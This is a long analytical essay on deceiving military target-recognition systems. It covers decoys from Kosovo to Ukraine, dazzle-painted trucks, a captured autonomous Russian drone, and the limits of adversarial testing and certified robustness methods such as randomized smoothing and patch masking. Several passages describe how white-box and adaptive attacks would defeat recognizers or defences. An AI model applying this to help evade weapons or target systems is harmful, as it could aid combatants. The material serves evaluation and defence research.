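### Counting tanks in Kosovo

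On 10 June 1999, as the 78-day bombing campaign ended, the Pentagon gave the figures in the first column below, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* reproduces. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, then ordered a survey. A British minister later gave Parliament most of the survey's results, which appear in Hansard (2000), the official record of debates.

| | Destroyed, according to the Pentagon in June | Destroyed or damaged, according to NATO in September | Wrecks found |
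|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 122 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 222 | 153 | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars | 454 | 389 | not given |

According to The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, which also gives the September figure for artillery, the survey's team of 35 visited 429 places in July and interviewed witnesses. The team examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. It found a wreck for 26 of them and accepted another 67 on other evidence. It attributed 19 to double reporting and nine to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

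Without the double reports, 162 strikes remain, and the nine decoys make up about 6% of them. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. The true share could be even higher, because the team accepted a pilot's report if just one other source, such as cockpit video, supported it. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine alleged that the investigators had made a case for only 77 hits, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes as separate kills.

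A missing wreck does not prove that the target was a decoy, since armies tow away damaged vehicles for repair or spare parts. Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, recounts in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that the Serbs left behind only the vehicles he had attacked in the last days of the war.

In 2000 Newsweek reported that the bombing had verifiably destroyed just 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* repeats the magazine's claim that the Air Force had suppressed the report containing these figures, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* responds that the document was a working draft. The official count also lists 14 tank wrecks. Much of the dispute over tanks was therefore about whether to count wrecks or credible reports.

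Haun saw more decoys as the war went on. In 2010 he returned to six of the places he had attacked and asked local people what he had hit. They confirmed his reports where he had seen the target itself, but not in the one case where he had inferred it from mud tracks. The tracks led from empty earth banks, like those the Serbs dug for their tanks, to a long metal barn. He had relied on the surroundings, much as a network does when it identifies a tank by the grass. Unexploded bombs kept him out of areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

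In Kosovo, the Serbs were deceiving human observers, who searched from above 10,000 feet, in Haun's case with binoculars, so the war is not direct evidence about learned recognizers. It does show how little evidence a survey can recover afterwards, and in Ukraine neither side can send a survey team behind the other's lines.

### Drones that imitate an armed drone's echo

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into the waves of explosive Shahed drones it sends to attack Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Foam and wood reflect little radar energy, so each decoy carries a Luneburg lens to strengthen its echo. The lens is a ball that slows radio waves most at its centre and hardly at all at its surface. It focuses an incoming radar pulse onto a point on its far side, where a metal layer reflects the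 pulse back the way it came.

Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, which for a large metal ball is simply the area of its silhouette. An ideal lens of radius *R*, seen by a radar of wavelength *λ*, has a cross-section of

*σ* = 4π³*R*⁴ / *λ*².

A lens 10 centimetres across therefore has a radar cross-section of 0.86 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the same as a metal ball just over a metre across. At 10 centimetres, it matches a ball only 31 centimetres across. An armed drone's echo is unlikely to change in the same proportion, so a defender with radars at both wavelengths could in principle compare the echoes to identify decoys, much as some missiles compare two infrared bands to reject flares. A decoy maker could respond by adding a second reflector.

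Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up half of the drones in Russian swarms. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, to which he links, reports an official figure of about 40% from the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat. These shares are easier to establish than the number of decoys in Kosovo because most drones that Ukraine shoots down fall on its own territory, where people can examine the wreckage.

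The 40% is the share of decoys among the drones Russia sent, and it doesn't show how many of those decoys drew fire. A crew that treats every such echo as an armed drone would be right 60% of the time. That may still be the best choice, given what an armed drone can do to a power station or a block of flats. Even if the crew knows how many decoys are in the air, it can still waste ammunition on them because it doesn't know which drones are decoys.

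The prices make this worthwhile for Russia. According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who shoots down a $10,000 decoy with a $500,000 missile spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. Using up to three Stings to bring down a $10,000 decoy costs less than the decoy itself. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

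### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, old car tyres began to appear on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers parked at their bases. The American news site TWZ suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored image. Newdick (2026) writes in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that a senior American official later confirmed this.

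In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used tyres as an example of how changes in appearance cause trouble for software. Once tyres lie on a plane's wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore was in a good position to know what American tests had found, but in the published remark named no model, gave no error rate and did not mention a missile missing a bomber because of tyres.

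Suppose a template matcher uses a template of ten pixels, five on a pale wing with readings of 8 and five on the darker ground with readings of 2. A bare bomber with the same readings has a correlation of 1 with the template. If tyres darken three of the five wing pixels to 2, the correlation falls to 0.5. A missile with a threshold of 0.8 would reject the bomber, although a person would recognize it at once.

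An attacker can respond to tyres placed on an aircraft by storing a new template in the missile. A commercial satellite photographed the tyres on a Tu-95 at Engels air base on 28 August 2023, which gave the attacker the picture needed for the template. The ground crew can then move the tyres, which takes less effort than producing and loading another template. A learned recognizer might cope with tyres it has never seen if it relies on the nose, tail and engines, or fail if it relies mostly on the outline of the wings, and only a test on that recognizer would show which.

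### Striped trucks

In late May and early June 2026, photographs circulated of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white patterns painted over their dark green. Newdick distinguishes two designs, broad straight stripes like a zebra's and swirling leaf shapes. Both cover nearly the whole truck, including the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy adopted in 1917 to make a ship's course and distance harder for submarine crews to judge.

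Ukraine was using drones with recognition software against trucks far behind the front at the time. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reproduces a post that attributes the same explanation to Russian military channels on Telegram, that the stripes should make the trucks harder for such drones to identify. This is better evidence of the stripes' purpose than guesses from abroad, but weaker than an order or a manual would be.

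Todd Humphreys, who heads a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, says in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the images the classifier learned from. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) adds that recognizers often depend on very specific features, which the stripes obscure. Unlike a computed patch, the paint requires no access to the recognizer, but it also comes with no calculation showing that it lowers the recognizer's score.

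Humphreys' explanation of how the stripes could work is sound in theory, and the Marines who hid under a cardboard box exploited the same weakness, but neither item reports an experiment. A simple one would be to photograph the same trucks from a drone before and after painting, then run a detector on both sets. The detector could still use many other cues, including a truck's outline, shadow and wheels and the road it drives on, so the paint could reduce detection a lot or hardly at all.

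Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV on 3 June that the stripes would not prevent his troops "in any way" from burning the trucks. He gave no figures, and he had reason not to tell the enemy if the paint worked. Still, he may well be right about his own regiment, and that would not contradict Humphreys. The stripes offer little protection once a pilot has marked a truck as the target. They might even make the truck easier to follow, because tracking software relies on distinctive details that it can find again in the next frame.

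How much the stripes matter therefore depends on how many drones search for trucks by themselves. Remote operators still fly battlefield drones, according to the laboratory's second item, from July. Newdick writes that a person is still involved in every critical decision with many AI-assisted drones, and supposes that the paint is meant for the phase when a drone searches automatically. An operator who watches the whole video will find a zebra-striped truck more easily than a green one.

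Thermal cameras limit the effect further. At the longer infrared wavelengths that many of them use, white and green paints usually radiate almost equally well, so stripes at the same temperature nearly disappear from the image, though a hot engine still shows. In strong sun, the white parts may stay cooler than the dark ones, leaving a faint pattern. According to a comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.

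The way the software combines the two cameras' scores can determine whether the drone detects a painted truck. Suppose the ordinary camera gives a striped truck a score of 0.2, the thermal camera gives it 0.9, and the drone needs 0.6 to raise an alarm. A program that takes the higher score detects the truck, while one that averages the two gets 0.55 and misses it. Taking the higher score would also raise more false alarms, since a warm rock would need a high score from only one camera to trigger one.

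### Retraining and the footage that feeds it

Humphreys expects any particular pattern to have "a brief shelf life". The Ukrainians would retrain the recognizer on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would begin again. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, attributes the same opinion to AI experts.

Each round takes time because drones have to film enough trucks with the new pattern, people have to label the pictures, and the developers have to retrain the network, check that it still recognizes plain trucks, and load it onto the drones. If this takes three weeks and the Russians change the pattern every six, a pattern that defeats the old network will work for three of those six weeks. If they change it every two weeks, each retrained network will arrive after the pattern it was trained on has gone. But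 repainting a whole fleet of trucks that often would be a great deal of work, and crews would also have to remove the old paint.

Developers could try to escape the cycle by training a network on simulated images of trucks painted with thousands of random patterns, which might teach it to disregard paint and rely on shape. Newdick notes that developers can train such algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but doubts whether they could cover an endless supply of patterns. He cites Moore's concern that programmers could put enormous effort into recognition and gain little once a new pattern appeared. Neither offers a measurement, and whether the approach would work depends on how well a network trained on some patterns recognizes trucks painted with others.

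Newdick also suggests teaching drones to hunt for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This would probably work for a while, but it would make the paint a spurious feature. The Russians could then stripe a shed or a wreck to attract drones, and a civilian lorry with bold markings might attract them too. Retraining on images of real striped trucks could also teach the network this shortcut unintentionally, if every striped object in those images were a military truck.

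The war has produced plenty of video for retraining recognizers. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will train AI drones on 500,000 hours of it, or 1.8 billion images at one frame per second. The footage includes weather, smoke, wrecks and real camouflage, which public collections mostly lack.

Even this much footage has gaps, because drones film what their operators point them at. A well-hidden vehicle that nobody noticed is either absent or present without a label. Videos of strikes show vehicles that somebody found. Labelers also have to decide which objects were real, often when nobody has inspected them on the ground. If a dummy launcher deceives both the operator and the labeler, it enters the training set as a launcher, and the network learns to accept dummies of that kind. A recognizer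 trained on the pilots' reports from Kosovo would have learned the same mistake.

### Dummies for people and for machines

In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of mannequins in military gear beside roads in Russian-occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) explains that the mannequins imitate the small mobile teams that shoot at drones. The channel's analysts said the decoys were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that detect and attack targets by themselves.

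This is an inference from photographs. Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking real fire teams since at least May, so the mannequins could equally be meant to fool human pilots. They might also lead a planner to send drones along another road. An unheated mannequin would not look like a living person to a thermal camera, at least on a cold night. In daylight, a network that has learned the shape of a man with a weapon might readily classify a mannequin as one, but nobody has published a case of this.

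Some dummies are plainly meant to fool people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that the Russians set up a fake Kozerog launcher in plain view, close to real weapons that were much better hidden. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade made the find public in December 2026. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area for the gun. The dummy is meant to be the first thing they find, so that they stop looking.

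Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, described another case in which the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a better shelter nearby. A recognizer that labelled the damaged vehicle "tank" would have been correct. A test that counts correct labels would therefore not detect any failure, even though the deception was about which tank had fired.

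These two tricks became known because Ukrainian soldiers saw through them. Dummies that succeed may go unreported for the rest of the war, since the soldiers who attacked them believe they hit a launcher. Published examples therefore overrepresent failures, and the Russians' own accounts, if they published any, would probably have the opposite bias.

Brüggmann (2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable dummy aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other equipment, mostly from China, in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The figure comes from the trade-data firm Import Genius, which concluded from the customs code that the goods were made of plastic sheeting. Brüggmann writes that the full-sized models can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar.

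If that description is accurate, checking a camera image against a thermal one will not expose every decoy, though it may help against paint. A thermal camera may still help a trained observer, because a heater warms one spot, whereas a running vehicle also warms its exhaust, wheels or tracks. The €110 million in customs records shows that somebody in Russia expects inflatables to be useful, but not that they deceive Ukrainian drones.

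### Recognition software in a wrecked drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation of the strike in August. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that the drone had chosen its final target without a human pilot. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar as calling this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

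The evidence for autonomy is fairly detailed. According to Meduza, an independent Russian news site, drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group of about six transmitted radio signals. They contained Jetson Orin modules, small robotics computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia, which makes the modules, confirmed the identification from photographs. The specialists believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick out an object there, such as a propane tank.

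The drone never reached a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. This was a navigation failure, so the case does not show how well the drone recognized propane tanks.

The software was unencrypted on both the module from this attack and those from intact test drones. Investigators could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and read in the code which kinds of objects it had learned to attack. With that list alone, people in Zaporizhzhia could hide their propane tanks or set up empty ones elsewhere as decoys.

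The published accounts do not say whether the investigators also recovered the network's parameters. But a drone with no radio link cannot send its pictures elsewhere for analysis, so it has to carry the network on board. If Ukrainian engineers had the parameters, they could prepare a white-box attack by computing a pattern that hides their propane tanks from this particular network. They could then print the pattern and test it by flying a camera past it at the drone's usual height before anyone had to rely on it.

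An enemy that captures a drone might find ways to fool its software without extracting the parameters. Anyone can buy the same kind of computer, so the enemy could load the captured software onto one and show it thousands of pictures of covered, painted or relocated tanks to see which ones it misses. The drone's designers could not limit the number of attempts. The search would still take work, and its results might not hold for a retrained network in a later version of the drone.

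The Insider adds that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August, though finding the module does not establish what the missile uses it for. Ukraine also risks having its recognizers captured. Meduza reports that it has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, and some drones fail to explode wherever they are used. Encryption would make their software harder to read, but the drone still has to decrypt the network to run it. Anyone who approves a recognizer for an expendable drone should therefore assume that the enemy will eventually have a copy to practise on.

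### Attempts without a hit rate

Photographs and videos can show that some trucks were painted with stripes and that some of those trucks burned anyway. To measure how much the stripes reduce detection, an analyst would need to know how many striped and plain trucks drove past searching drones, and how many of each the drones detected.

Counts of destroyed trucks do not show whether painted stripes protect them without counts of how many striped and plain trucks used the road. Suppose drones destroy 30 plain trucks and 10 striped ones in a month. If 300 plain trucks and 50 striped ones used the road, the drones hit 10% of the plain trucks and 20% of the striped ones. Even these rates would be misleading if the Russians had painted only the trucks on the most dangerous routes. Neither army publishes such counts, and the Russians cannot know how many drones had a truck in view and did not attack.

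Footage of a strike also rarely shows why a weapon missed. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The institute mentions the incident alongside reports of glitches in the drone's automatic lock, though a viewer could take the debris for an effective decoy. It also notes that Western experts doubted how automated the Lancet was. Combat footage of the Lancet showed it hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show it going after camouflaged targets.

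Maurin argues that armies should aim their deceptions at the enemy's automated systems, but he acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He hypothesizes that a false signature may work when the enemy first meets it, and that a recognizer trained on confirmed examples will then label it as fake. He founded a company that develops decoys, so he would have had a commercial reason to claim more.

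Maurin did see one deception work against people. In January 2025, at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, he made a false radio call, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, the thermal camera of a drone overhead showed two soldiers come out of a bunker with an apparent prisoner and begin checking the trench. Maurin knew the trick had worked because he could watch the enemy react. A driver whose striped truck arrives safely cannot tell whether a drone failed to recognize it or there was no drone.

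## What a test or a mathematical proof can guarantee against a deceiver

A tester on a range can count how many vehicles passed the sensor and how many the recognizer missed, which the driver of a striped truck cannot do. From these counts the tester can calculate a limit on the recognizer's failure rate. The limit holds only while the vehicles and scenes stay like those in the test, and a deceiver tries to change them.

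### What a clean record shows

Suppose a recognizer fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The approximation is too rough when there are very few trials. For DARPA's eight Marines, it gives an upper limit of 38% on the detection rate, while the exact formula gives 31%.

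If 300 video frames of one tank come from ten passes of a drone, and the recognizer tends to get a whole pass right or wrong, the tester has about ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 26% rather than 1%. The count also restarts after retraining, because the new network may fail on different scenes. If all 300 trials took place on a dry range in July, the 1% limit applies only to those conditions.

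### Average-case and worst-case error

Suppose that one scene in 1,000 contains a pattern that defeats the recognizer, such as a certain arrangement of shadows across a roof. The chance that 300 random trials include no such scene is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. In that case, if the recognizer makes no other errors, the tester correctly reports a failure rate below 1%, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an enemy who learns about the pattern can paint it on every roof, and the recognizer will then fail every time.

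A run of 3,000 trials would have a 95% chance of turning up this particular pattern. A computed patch is much harder to find by chance. Even a 10-by-10-pixel square in black and white can take about 10³⁰ forms, so no programme of random trials will find the few that an attacker's search would find.

Two formulas express the difference. Let *ℓ* be 1 when the recognizer's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E stand for the average over scenes *x* with correct labels *y*. A test on random scenes estimates

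average-case error = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

Let *B*(*x*) be the set of all the altered versions of a scene that the enemy could produce. The quantity that matters against a deceiver, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines in the same way, is

worst-case error = E[max over *x*′ in *B*(*x*) of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)].

In a hypothetical set of 100 scenes with one tank in each, nets would hide 30 of the tanks from the recognizer, paint would hide 25, and parking under trees would hide 40. At least one of these methods would work for 70 of the tanks. If the crews chose a method at random, the recognizer would miss about 32% of the tanks. If each crew knew which method worked in its own scene, the recognizer would miss 70%.

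The second formula also requires someone to say what belongs in *B*(*x*). It can be defined as every image that differs from the original by less than some amount, but an army can make changes larger than any such limit.

### Failed attacks and broken defences

Testers usually estimate worst-case error by attacking the recognizer themselves. If they find alterations that fool it in 40 out of 100 scenes, the worst-case error on those 100 scenes is at least 40%. If they find none, it could still be anything up to 100%. The result depends on how hard the testers tried and how good their methods were, and computer scientists have a long record of overrating defences on this kind of evidence.

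NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two studies that defeated existing defences in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which they designed after studying how each defence worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that, between those two studies, adaptive attacks got past seven of nine defences accepted by one leading conference in 2018. Those seven only obscured the information that attackers use.

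A defence can obscure that information by, for example, rounding the brightness of every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives the image. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then changes nothing, so an attacker who calculates the effect of slightly brightening each pixel gets zero almost everywhere, and the attack stalls. The damaging patterns still exist, because raising a pixel from 0.44 to 0.46 moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. The attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding when calculating which way to change the pixels, then restoring it when checking the result. A red team that used only the standard attack would wrongly report that the recognizer was robust.

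*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports another adaptive attack, which bypasses state-of-the-art defences that alter the scores a network gives out. It adds that few researchers have studied adaptive attacks by someone who can only query the network. An enemy who had captured a drone but had no access to its network's parameters would be in this position.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), is the broadest comparison of defences against patches. They tested 11 defences on pictures of people, using 94 kinds of patch. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, which finds the patch and blanks it out, but hardly affected PAD, a similar defence. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large, complicated model, which makes it hard to calculate how to change the patch. PAD's result should be treated with caution, because many of the broken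 defences had looked strong for much the same reason. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, during which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 600 metres.

NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, and notes that many don't do this thoroughly because it is difficult and slow. It still considers adversarial testing worthwhile because it can close off many lines of attack and make others harder. But most available defences have no provable guarantee, and NIST suggests that organizations using AI where the stakes are high may need measures beyond such testing. A red team's failure to find a way in is best taken as evidence of what a team with its skills and access can do in, say, two weeks, whereas an enemy may have two years.

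### Certificates from random noise

A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the recognizer's answer, whatever the attack. NIST lists three kinds of defence that have held up so far. Two of them, randomized smoothing and formal verification, provide such a proof, while adversarial training does not. Formal verification, in which a program analyses every calculation inside the network, gives firm guarantees but does not yet scale to the largest networks. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) proposes formal methods as a complement to physical tests.

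Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes thousands of copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common answer. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies that get each answer can change only by a limited amount.

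Let *σ* be the strength of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that the network labels "tank". In the simplest form of the theorem, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The theorem measures an alteration by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

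Suppose *σ* is 0.5, and the network labels 9,820 of 10,000 noisy copies "tank". Allowing for chance in the sample, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 97.7%. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.0, so *R* is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0, and every alteration smaller than 1.0 leaves the answer at "tank". If the network had labeled only 84% of the copies "tank", Φ⁻¹ would be 1.0 and *R* would be 0.5.

An alteration of 1.0 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, it could change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and changing each by half the brightness range makes an alteration of √3,072 × 0.5, or about 28, far more than the certificate covers. Even a barely visible change of 8/255 of the brightness range to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels measures about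 12.

Researchers usually report the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The table shows results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved on the original method by removing most of the noise from each copy before it reaches the network, and by training the network on the noise remover's worst errors.

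| Size of alteration | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The progress is large, although the newer figures come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Many images still have no useful certificate, and larger certificates need stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. The newer network classified 79% of unaltered images correctly with the weaker noise and 68% with the stronger noise.

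Computing time is another obstacle for a weapon. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tight certificate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for a single image. At 100 runs a second, that is between 100 seconds and about 17 minutes. Lin and colleagues propose a method that is up to 494 times faster on small computers, including one from the same Jetson Orin family as the modules in the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. But their method treats part of the network as linear near each image, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

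### Certificates against patches

A patch can change a small area of the image by any amount, so it needs a different kind of proof. Most current methods cover parts of the image with blank masks. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, first chooses a set of masks such that any patch of the assumed size must lie completely under at least one of them. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the area), 36 masks are enough, each 64 by 64 pixels, arranged in a six-by-six grid with a new mask starting every 33 pixels.

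The program runs the network on the image with each mask in turn. If all 36 answers are the same, it returns that answer. If some differ from the majority, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and combines it with every other mask, one at a time. If all the doubly masked images for that mask give the same minority answer, the program returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

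The proof requires the network to recognize the unpatched vehicle correctly under every pair of masks. If it does and an enemy then adds a patch, one of the masks will cover the patch completely, making the image identical to a masked image without a patch. The network therefore answers correctly with that mask in place, whatever second mask the program adds. If a dissenting mask leads to a wrong answer, the program will at some point pair it with the mask that hides the patch. The network will then give the right answer, so the wrong answer will not be unanimous. This holds even if the enemy knows how the defense works.

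Checking all 36 single masks and 630 pairs takes 666 runs of the network. PatchCleanser's best network is certified on 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, and classifies 83.9% correctly when there is no patch. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report certifying 75.5% with a much faster method that uses a single round of masks. They prove that the masks cover every possible patch position several times, but not that the vote afterwards always gives the right answer. The voting rule accepts an answer that appears exactly as often as there are masks covering the patch, and otherwise falls back on the majority. Suppose six of 36 masks cover the patch and correctly give "tank", and the patch turns 29 of the other 30 answers to "truck". "Tank" then has seven votes, not the required six, so the rule chooses "truck". Because the vote can fail in this way,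 PatchCleanser's lower figure is safer to rely on.

These figures depend heavily on how developers train the network. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two networks that recognize traffic signs. With ordinary training, only 1.7% and 4.8% of test images had a certificate, because the training images included no signs with pieces missing. Training on masked images raised these shares to 53.5% and 60.0%.

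Masking would be harder with vehicles seen from the air. In the newer radar collection ATRNet-STAR, a typical vehicle spans about 45 pixels, so a 64-by-64 mask would hide the whole vehicle, and a network could identify it only from the surrounding ground. Smaller masks would protect only against smaller patches. The guarantee also covers only patches up to the assumed size. Lyu and colleagues found that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell almost to zero when the patch grew to 130 pixels on a side.

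A weaker certificate guarantees only that the system will detect a harmful patch and raise a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to images that earlier methods had to leave out, including some that the network gets wrong even without a patch. A warning is useful if an analyst can look at the image, but a drone without a radio link would have to decide by itself whether to attack.

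### Certificates for detectors

Most certificates apply to networks that give one label to one image. *LipSSD* (2026) explains that detectors are harder to certify because they return more than a single label. It adds that formal proofs do not yet extend to large detection networks, and that the version of smoothing made for detectors is hard to use where speed is critical.

ObjectSeeker, a masking defence for detectors, runs an ordinary detector on many partly masked copies of a picture and pools the objects it finds. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that it certifies two to six times as many objects as earlier methods, while losing about 1% of performance on ordinary images. Zheng's group compared it with defences that carry no guarantee, using average precision for finding people with the YOLOv3 detector under a standard patch attack.

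| Defence | Guarantee | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| DetectorGuard | yes | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| ObjectSeeker | yes | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| PAD | no | 86.6% | 80.2% |
| NutNet | no | 87.4% | 84.0% |

The defences with a guarantee did worse against this attack than PAD and NutNet, but a stronger attack could lower the scores of those two by an unknown amount. A certified detection will survive any attack that stays within the guarantee's assumptions. These include the number and size of the patches, which the tester has to fix beforehand, while a crew with a printer can use five. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises steeply with each additional patch.

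### Why certificates do not cover decoys

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, not that it is right. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every possible image. Every answer it gives has a certificate, but most are wrong. One of the paper's four authors works for Australia's defence research agency.

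If the recognizer labels 98% of the noisy copies of an inflatable tank's image "tank", the decoy receives the same certificate as the real tank in the worked example. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the recognizer will keep giving the wrong label when the pixels change within the certified limit. No limit on pixel changes or patch size applies to the decoy itself, because the enemy built another object with a tank's shape and heat instead of altering a picture of a tank.

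Improving a network's certified robustness may make it worse at detecting decoys. Certification favors networks that ignore small differences between images, but telling a good decoy from a tank may depend on small differences such as a seam or a missing exhaust. Nobody seems to have measured this on military decoys.

The proofs also don't cover some kinds of concealment. Netting can hide more of the picture than any patch the proofs assume. Cullen and colleagues point out that turning or shifting an object can change pixel values greatly, even though a person would say little had changed, and the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such a change.

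In laboratory tests, researchers know the correct label and start from an unattacked image. A system in use does not know the label, and its image may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can guarantee recovering the right answer from an already patched image. If that is correct, it closes one important gap between testing and use for patches, but it does not help against decoys, which have no patch to mask.

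Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" could lead users to neglect other protection. They also consider the opposing view, that any proven improvement is better than none. That view is reasonable if whoever approves the weapon states the limit along with the guarantee. A test report could usefully include the sentence "No patch covering less than 2% of the image can hide this truck," but it would be false to describe the recognizer as "robust against deception."

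### Turning away unfamiliar objects

A recognizer that must choose from a fixed list may call a combine harvester a tank. Developers can add a check that measures how much an image differs from the training images and rejects the image if the difference is too great. This should catch some harvesters, sheds and crude dummies.

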